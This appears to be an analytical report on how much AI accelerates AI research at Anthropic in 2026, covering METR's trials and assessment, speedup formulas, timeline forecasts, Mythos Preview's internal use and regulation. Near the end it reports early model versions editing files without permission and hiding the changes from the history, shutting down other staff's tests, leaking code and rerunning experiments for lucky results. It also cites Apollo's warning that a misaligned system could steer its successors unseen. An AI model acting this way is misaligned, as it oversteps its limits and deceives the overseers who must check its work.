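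METR's own 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that both surveyed people about their gains from AI and measured those gains in a field experiment. The programmers' estimates were too favourable by about 40 percentage points. Correcting later surveys by the same amount gives different results depending on how the correction is made.

Producing four times as much means each task takes 25% of its original time. The programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had actually added 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. Adding that gap to 25% gives 64% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.6. The correction can also be made by multiplying. The programmers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and 25% times 1.5 is about 38% of the original time, a speedup of about 2.7. The first result is close to Greenblatt's guess, and the second is slightly above Kwa's estimate.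 Neither deserves much confidence, since the error was measured in 16 people using much weaker tools, and Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with AI.

In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been correcting for the errors that their colleagues had documented, which would suggest that awareness of such errors changes people's answers. METR acknowledged that its staff might have overcorrected.

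People also exaggerate AI's contributions to particular discoveries. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions of its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but were smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

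Survey design can push answers down as well as up. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's main criticism of Anthropic's survey evidence concerned a different survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 staff whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher. METR objected that the lowest probability on offer was "<50%", which could mean anything from 0% to nearly an even chance. Anthropic also told respondents that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. It then asked the five people whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify them, but did not do the same for those who saw little risk. In the original version of its review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

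METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but it based that view on other evidence. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress while people still chose the direction of research. A model that could not replace a junior researcher might therefore still greatly affect the field's pace.

### From one researcher to a whole field

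Even an exact figure for serial labor acceleration would not be the speedup of AI research as a whole, because faster researchers still have to wait for compute. Anthropic gives this as a reason why a fourfold gain in output has not doubled its progress, since a promising idea needs testing at large scale. Greenblatt estimates the effect with a rough formula:

research speed = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

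The exponents are guesses about how much labour and compute each contribute. Better methods also account for only about two-thirds of AI progress, by Greenblatt's estimate, and the rest comes from training models with more compute, which AI help for researchers does not speed up directly. With no increase in compute for experiments, the three estimates for Anthropic then imply:

| Serial labor acceleration | Speed of AI research | Speed of AI progress |
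|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 (the poll, taken literally) | 2.14 | 1.76 |

Estimates of how much AI speeds up progress therefore differ less than estimates of how much it speeds up researchers, but the disagreement is still serious. Over five years, progress that is 18% faster delivers nearly one extra year of advances, and progress that is 76% faster delivers nearly four. The exponents are also uncertain. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put the speed of progress in the middle row between 1.2 and 1.6.

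Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would require an uplift of around 40 times, about ten times what it had observed, whereas Greenblatt's formula requires only about 5.3 times. Anthropic must have used a different model of how uplift affects progress, but it has not published the calculation. In a later assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable successor, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling caused by AI, based partly on internal measures that it also kept private.

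These progress figures all describe one company with plenty of compute and early access to its own models. A lab with weaker models may gain less, and one short of skilled staff may gain more. Surveys of individuals can also miss research that agents do with little human involvement and changes in how a company organises its work. The evidence suggests that AI was speeding up research inside at least one leading lab by early 2026, but it does not show how much AI was speeding up research across the field.

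These trials and surveys provide even less evidence about the balance between safety and capabilities, because none of them reports results separately for safety and capabilities researchers. The nearest thing to a comparison is the low figure from METR's own staff, many of whom study the dangers of AI. METR said this figure might be low because its staff do different tasks from other people, but it leaned towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings.

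Without that comparison, we can't tell whether AI help would increase or reduce the amount of safety work done before the deadline. Suppose Kwa's figure of a 2.5-times speedup held at every leading lab, so that AI progress ran 1.44 times as fast. If safety researchers also became 2.5 times faster and needed little compute, the safety work done before the deadline would rise from ten years' worth to about 17. If they spent most of their day on the kind of thinking AI could not help with, and became only 1.3 times faster, it would fall to about nine.

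## Anthropic in 2026: measured acceleration at a leading lab

Trials and polls measure how much faster people work, but how soon dangerous AI arrives depends on how much faster the AI improves. Anthropic has released evidence on that too. In June 2026 it published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how close the company is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. It then let METR study its internal data from August to October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration came from AI.

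### Anthropic's own figures

The number of lines of code that the typical Anthropic engineer added each day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high, the increase from which Kwa estimated a research speedup. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it reflects the number of lines and not their quality. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote.

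More code doesn't necessarily lead to more good ideas, either. One reader of Kwa's post said they were testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude decides whether each session succeeded and the mix of tasks changes over time. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this work would normally take two to three days.

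A more controlled test uses the same task for every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

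The size of the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic advises readers to compare models with each other and with the human result. The figure does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The improvement within a year is still very large, but people had already chosen the goal and the way to measure success, and researchers seldom start with both.

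Another test comes closer to measuring research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone off course. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

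Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. It may still be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone else has chosen.

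### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from Anthropic itself, and several rely on Claude to judge Claude. In November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

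METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not cover uncertainty about the method. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

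Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but they don't rule out a jump followed by faster progress. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. On that reading, Anthropic is still accelerating, but part of the past year's gain came from a one-time jump.

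AP (2026) reported that the result showed Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and checkable answers.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

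Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is going through a change that OpenAI went through earlier. In 2024 OpenAI began large-scale training of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and its scores on Epoch AI's index started to rise about twice as fast. AI agents of that time could not have caused this. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's scores show a similar acceleration about a year later. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If AI assistance were the cause at Anthropic, it would be a coincidence that the acceleration was the same size as OpenAI's.

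METR's guess partly allows for this, because it is about why progress is fast now, not why it first sped up. A new training method may give a burst of easy gains, and AI help may then keep up the pace as those gains run out. But the public benchmark data can't separate the two causes, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. METR had ruled out compute for training the final models as an explanation, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI lets them produce many more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli counts that increase and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

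A rough calculation with Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. The formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup in proportional terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. One could reply that AI still caused the rest indirectly, by making the extra compute worth buying. The distinction matters most for policy, because if fast progress needs a matching increase in experiment compute, a government could slow a lab by limiting that compute, however good the lab's AI researchers become. Tadepalli draws the same conclusion.

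### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR stated that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these confidential details because they might help other developers move faster.

Kees and Janus's worry about cyborg tools applies here on a much larger scale. An account of where AI speeds up a leading lab, and by how much, could show less careful developers what to copy. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such an account from its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

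The redactions make the most important claims the hardest to check. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training, its own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the public can't read its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The full evidence would still have left questions open, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

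*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

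A factor of two matters because Anthropic has written it into its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
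- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks it already has. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

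The central estimate is so close to two that small choices about what to count determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If AI accounts for only 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its own contribution is 1.7-fold. According to Cotra's summary, however, the policy's threshold is met if the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy than a doubling from AI alone.

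### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that doubled progress is a much bigger change than it sounds. She works backwards from progress to labour and concludes that AI can double progress only by speeding up the researchers far more than twofold.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more ability from the same compute. The two multiply, so their growth rates add. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress and compute one-third, and total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must now supply 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 of the old total, which is 2.5 times their old contribution. If they used to supply half, the multiple is 3. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

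The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and if labour and experiment compute matter equally, then

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speedup. Making algorithms improve two to three times faster therefore requires labour to be four to nine times faster.

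The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. In an invented example, each advance takes 10% more work than the one before, and a lab makes ten a year. After a year, the next advance takes 2.6 times as much work, and the lab keeps its pace by hiring and buying compute. If AI lets the lab make 20 advances in a year, the next one takes 6.7 times as much work. Hiring and compute still cover a factor of 2.6, so AI has to supply another factor of 2.6 to keep up the faster pace. Because Anthropic's progress has been fast for months, Cotra raises the estimate of today's labour speedup to about ten.

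The figure of ten refers to serial labor acceleration, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every day in the outside world. Cotra thinks that probably no amount of hiring could have matched this acceleration.

Of the assumptions behind this figure, the equal weight of labour and experiment compute matters most. Across the exponents for labour that Greenblatt finds plausible, and before any allowance for harder ideas, the required speedup of labour changes as follows:

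| Labour's exponent | Algorithms improve 2 times faster | Algorithms improve 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The derivation also assumes that METR's doubling is correct, that AI caused most of it, and that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli's objection applies directly to the last assumption. If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute, labour would need to be only twice as productive, rather than four times, for algorithms to improve twice as fast.

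Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speedup from internal models at about 12 times, but these reports are weak evidence. Correcting that figure for the error in METR's 2025 trial, in the same way as the fourfold poll result, gives a speedup of about 2 times if the error is added to task time and about 8 times if task time is multiplied by it. Staff reports may well be more accurate now, but no trial has tested them.

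The reports cast doubt on Anthropic's earlier view that doubling its progress would take a 40-fold uplift. If progress has roughly doubled with a reported uplift of only 12-fold, a given uplift speeds up progress more than the company assumed. Greenblatt's formula, which requires an uplift of about 5.3-fold, fits the new evidence better. But Greenblatt had underestimated the uplift itself. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

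### A forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task.

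METR's report was the largest single influence on the change. Lifland and colleagues derive from it that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. None of their August models had given more than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
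| Extend the growth in speedups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its work is | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early. The first three methods leave out the further speedup that comes as AI takes over more of the research, and including it would make their dates earlier. The full model includes that speedup and gives the earliest date, though the date is later if the model must also match a much smaller AI effect in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because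 they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling may contain errors, but thought these unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the shorter timelines but is less confident about what comes after them. Davidson splits the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research, which produces more capable AI. Recent evidence suggests that the first stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second depends on compute. Some economists have argued that extra labour achieves little without extra compute, but a doubling of progress driven by labour rules out the strong version of that view. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, though, and some better algorithms may show their advantage only in larger training runs. So Davidson is unsure whether progress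 will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which is more than society can handle.

AI's lack of research taste could also delay what the forecast predicts. Anthropic concedes that Claude still lags far behind people in choosing goals, and that current training methods may never close the gap. But it argues that AI seldom advances through great insights. Researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is already good at that. If Claude does everything except set the direction, each researcher can steer much more work. This is a good argument that progress will stay fast without better taste, but it doesn't show that AI could replace the researchers. The AI Futures Project's first method assumes that taste will keep improving at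 its recent rate.

The benchmarks are another source of doubt because they reward answers that a computer or an expert can check. The newsletter Understanding AI made the same complaint about METR's best-known test, which measures how long a task AI can complete. It also noted that recent models solve some of the test's hardest problems, so the test can no longer place a firm upper limit on their abilities. METR's evaluators have the same difficulty with newer models. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. These measurement problems could hide a slowdown on messy work or an acceleration that the tests are too easy to register.

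### What doubled progress means for safety research

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models gain abilities. This is evidence about *a*, the speed of capabilities progress in the model from the first section, but not about *b*, the speed of safety research. If AI raises *a* to 1.7 and keeps it there, dangerous AI that was ten years away arrives in just under six. Safety researchers can still do the ten years' worth of work in that time if AI makes them 1.7 times faster too.

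That requirement is modest next to the tenfold speedup that Cotra infers for labour. By Amdahl's law, safety researchers would meet it if AI made a little under half of their work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged. If AI sped up 80% of their work tenfold, they would finish about 21 years' worth of research at the old pace before the deadline. If it sped up only 20%, they would finish about seven. The need for compute for training and experiments limits how much capabilities progress gains from faster researchers, but safety work that needs little compute could keep more of the gain.

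Which of these cases applies depends on how much safety work has checkable answers. METR's doubling concerns tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's most impressive result, the 52-fold speedup, comes from a task with an exact measure of success. Researchers can sometimes define such a measure for a safety problem, as Anthropic did when it had Claude work on how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Judgements about whether a new system is hiding its intentions are much harder to score, and the evidence for a large speedup is weakest for work of that kind.

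The calculation also assumes that *a* stays at 1.7. Lifland and colleagues expect it to rise, and they do not think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by the time they build one. If they are right about 2027, safety researchers have about a year left to benefit from AI help, even if much better help arrives near the end of that year.

Public institutions have even less time to react. In August, Anthropic privately estimated a speedup that was already close to twofold, but the public didn't learn of it until November. At double speed, Anthropic's models would have progressed as much in those three months as they previously did in about six. Anthropic has offered to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same, but negotiating such an agreement would not speed up along with AI development.

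## Claude Mythos Preview: use inside the lab before others have access

Anthropic's staff did some of this faster research with models that nobody else could use. AI companies try new models on their own work before selling them, and outsiders seldom learn when this internal use began. Anthropic published the date for Claude Mythos Preview, so anyone can work out how long Anthropic had the model before others did.

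### From staff to the public in 105 days

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). For the first time, the company had held a new model back from general staff use for 24 hours of safety tests. A small team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including attempts to make the model steal its own weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own.

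Anthropic then discovered that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. On 7 April it announced the model but said it had decided not to make it generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. They included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds frontier models itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the aim was to give defenders a head start. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

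OpenAI released a strong rival, GPT‑5.5, on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Anthropic followed on 9 June with its own public version, Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with added filters for dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

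Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled the models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July.

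| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff got Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use begins | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; about 50 organisations get access | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers | 108 |
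| By 1 July | Global access to Fable 5 returns | 127 |

### How far ahead the staff were

For the first 42 days, almost nobody outside Anthropic had access to the model except a few pilot users and testers such as METR. The date Anthropic's lead ended depends on how closely another model has to match it to count as having caught up.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks and found that both far exceeded the earlier trend. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

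The gap was wider in programming. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% (Buntz, 2026, *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*). Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's customers could use, scored 64.3%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were practically tied on some other benchmarks, and Buntz cautions that such comparisons are imprecise.

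So outsiders had something comparable after 58 days for some purposes and after 105 days for others. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was shorter than its lead over the public, because OpenAI's staff presumably used GPT-5.5 before its release too, but we can't tell from the release dates how much shorter.

Fable 5 may not have ended the lead in building frontier AI, because one of its filters detects attempts to speed up that work, such as requests for help with the systems that train large models or with AI chip design. Anthropic's apps then send the request to the older Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company does not want to speed up developers who may lack matching safeguards. Anthropic expects the filter not to affect most AI research, but it launched its new filters with broad coverage and planned to make them more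 precise later.

It is harder to tell how much the private model helped with research. An outside partner gave an early version a machine learning problem with no published solution. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the problem had a clear goal and quick feedback. In everyday use, Mythos Preview sometimes did poor science. After one attempt to speed up some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Only one of the 18 staff members Anthropic asked thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

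### How a lead could grow

Whether the loop of better tools, faster research and stronger models lengthens a lead depends on what the rivals are doing in the meantime.

Suppose a lab's pace depends only on the quality of its own tools, and a rival is 58 days behind. In 58 days, the rival will have the tools the leader has today and will work at the leader's present pace. The rival therefore stays 58 days behind however fast both labs become, but the gap in ability widens as they speed up. If both labs come to work twice as fast, a 58-day delay equals 116 days of progress at the old pace.

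The delay itself grows only if the leader has an advantage that the rival does not get later. Keeping the model private can be one, because engineers at rival labs also use the best public models. In an invented example, the leader works at 1.5 times its old speed with its private model over the 105 days before Fable 5, while the rival works at 1.2 times its old speed with public ones. The leader makes about 158 days' worth of progress and the rival makes 126. The rival would need another 26 days at its faster speed to catch up, so the lead would have grown by nearly four weeks. A filter that stops rivals from using the public version for AI development would preserve that advantage after release.

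There is little sign that this loop produced Mythos Preview. The model was above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but the company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

Anthropic also argued that any speedup from AI before April would have come from older models and so would not be evidence about Mythos Preview's effect. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought the opposite followed, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should do so even more.

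In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as evidence against a compounding loop. Given what METR had found by October, the loop may have mattered more for later models than for Mythos Preview.

### What limits it

The main limit is that rivals build similar models. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI found that both models had broken its trend. The jump probably didn't depend wholly on a secret that only one company knew.

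Secrets are also hard to keep. A researcher who changes jobs can't take the model but can remember why an experiment worked. California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. The tools can leak secrets too. An early version of Mythos Preview put some internal code on a public web page against the wishes of the employee using it.

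Once a lab sells access to a model, competitors can also train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Fable 5 has a filter against this too. Competitors can't distill a model that stays inside the lab, so the lab has a commercial reason to delay its release.

However, a lab that withholds its best model risks losing customers, and frontier labs rely on customers and investors to pay for chips. Anthropic acknowledged that it had favoured broad filters over precise ones to launch Fable 5 sooner.

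Chips limit the lead more directly because the new ideas need testing. By Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, a rival whose staff work half as fast can match the leader's pace with

2^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 2.3 times as much compute for experiments.

A richer rival could therefore cancel out a large advantage in tools, but only if it can get the chips, and the leading labs depend on many of the same suppliers.

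### Time for safety, or power out of sight

A careful developer can use a lead to slow down and work on safety without being overtaken, and to keep strong tools from people who would misuse them. Glasswing is a fairly good example of the second use. For two months, defenders could look for flaws using a model that attackers did not have, which is differential technological development in practice.

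Internal use also revealed problems that the 24-hour review had missed. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history. Another, when asked to stop a single test, shut down every similar test on the server, including those of other staff. Anthropic changed the training and found no clear case of the final version covering up its actions. If Anthropic had released an early version in February, these problems would have been discovered on customers' computers.

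But a lead of this size gives a lab little time for research. In Gan's scenario, where the danger has to halve nearly six times, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would achieve about two-thirds of a halving in 58 days and slightly more than one halving in 105 days. The danger would have to fall several times faster for a lead of two or three months to make much difference. A lab might also not use the time for safety. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that it slowed its capabilities research while it was ahead.

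Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued against private use in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The report warned that a misaligned system could gain influence over the research that produces its successors, without anyone outside the company being able to notice. It also warned that a system working as intended could give a single company enormous power, because automated research could take the company's abilities far beyond everyone else's before governments knew.

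Mythos Preview is some evidence of the first danger. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. It does not think they had hidden goals, and the incidents look more like reckless attempts to finish a task. But approval came after a one-day review whose tests could not imitate the long sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared, so a model with worse intentions might also have passed.

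The evidence for the second danger is weaker so far. A lead of two or three months, with OpenAI close behind, is far from dominance. But a lead of the same length could become more serious as research speeds up, because more progress would happen in that time.

Private use also left outsiders poorly informed. Redwood Research complained in April that Anthropic's brief account of its staff survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company. Outsiders could not check that account by trying the model. METR's later study at Anthropic partly addressed this complaint, but by then the company was using newer models.

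Safety researchers outside the lab were at a disadvantage too. In April an independent alignment researcher had to use Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, while people at Anthropic, including those working on capabilities, had Mythos Preview. In the first section's model, *a* rose inside the lab before *b* could rise outside it. Anthropic's own safety staff also had Mythos Preview, so the damage depends on how much important safety work happens elsewhere. The gap has not closed completely. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes that give security teams and life scientists access to the latest version. Most alignment researchers belong to neither group, though they can use Fable 5.2, the same model with filters. Some have proposed giving safety researchers access first.

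On balance, Anthropic had good reason to hold the model back, because the danger from hacking was concrete and defenders used the time. It had a much weaker case for keeping the model secret, since it could have told the public, or at least a regulator, in February without giving anyone access. A public announcement would have helped rivals somewhat by showing that such a model was possible, but they learned this six weeks later anyway.

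### What the rules require of internal use

Under Anthropic's policy, its regular Risk Reports must cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The February report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

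The 42 days before Anthropic's announcement could fit between two quarterly summaries, which are confidential. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others. It defines catastrophic risk as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. That definition doesn't cover doubling the speed of AI research, so a lab can comply fully without telling anyone how fast its research is going.

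Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, close to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Faster reports would help with incidents like those at Anthropic, if such incidents were serious enough to qualify. Like SB 53, the act focuses on catastrophic harm, so a lab whose internal model speeds up research without causing an incident would not have to report anything under that deadline.

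The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to manage serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model goes on sale. But their detailed report on a model is not due until they put it on the European market. The AI Act's preamble also makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether that exception covers a model that writes the code for the company's next product.

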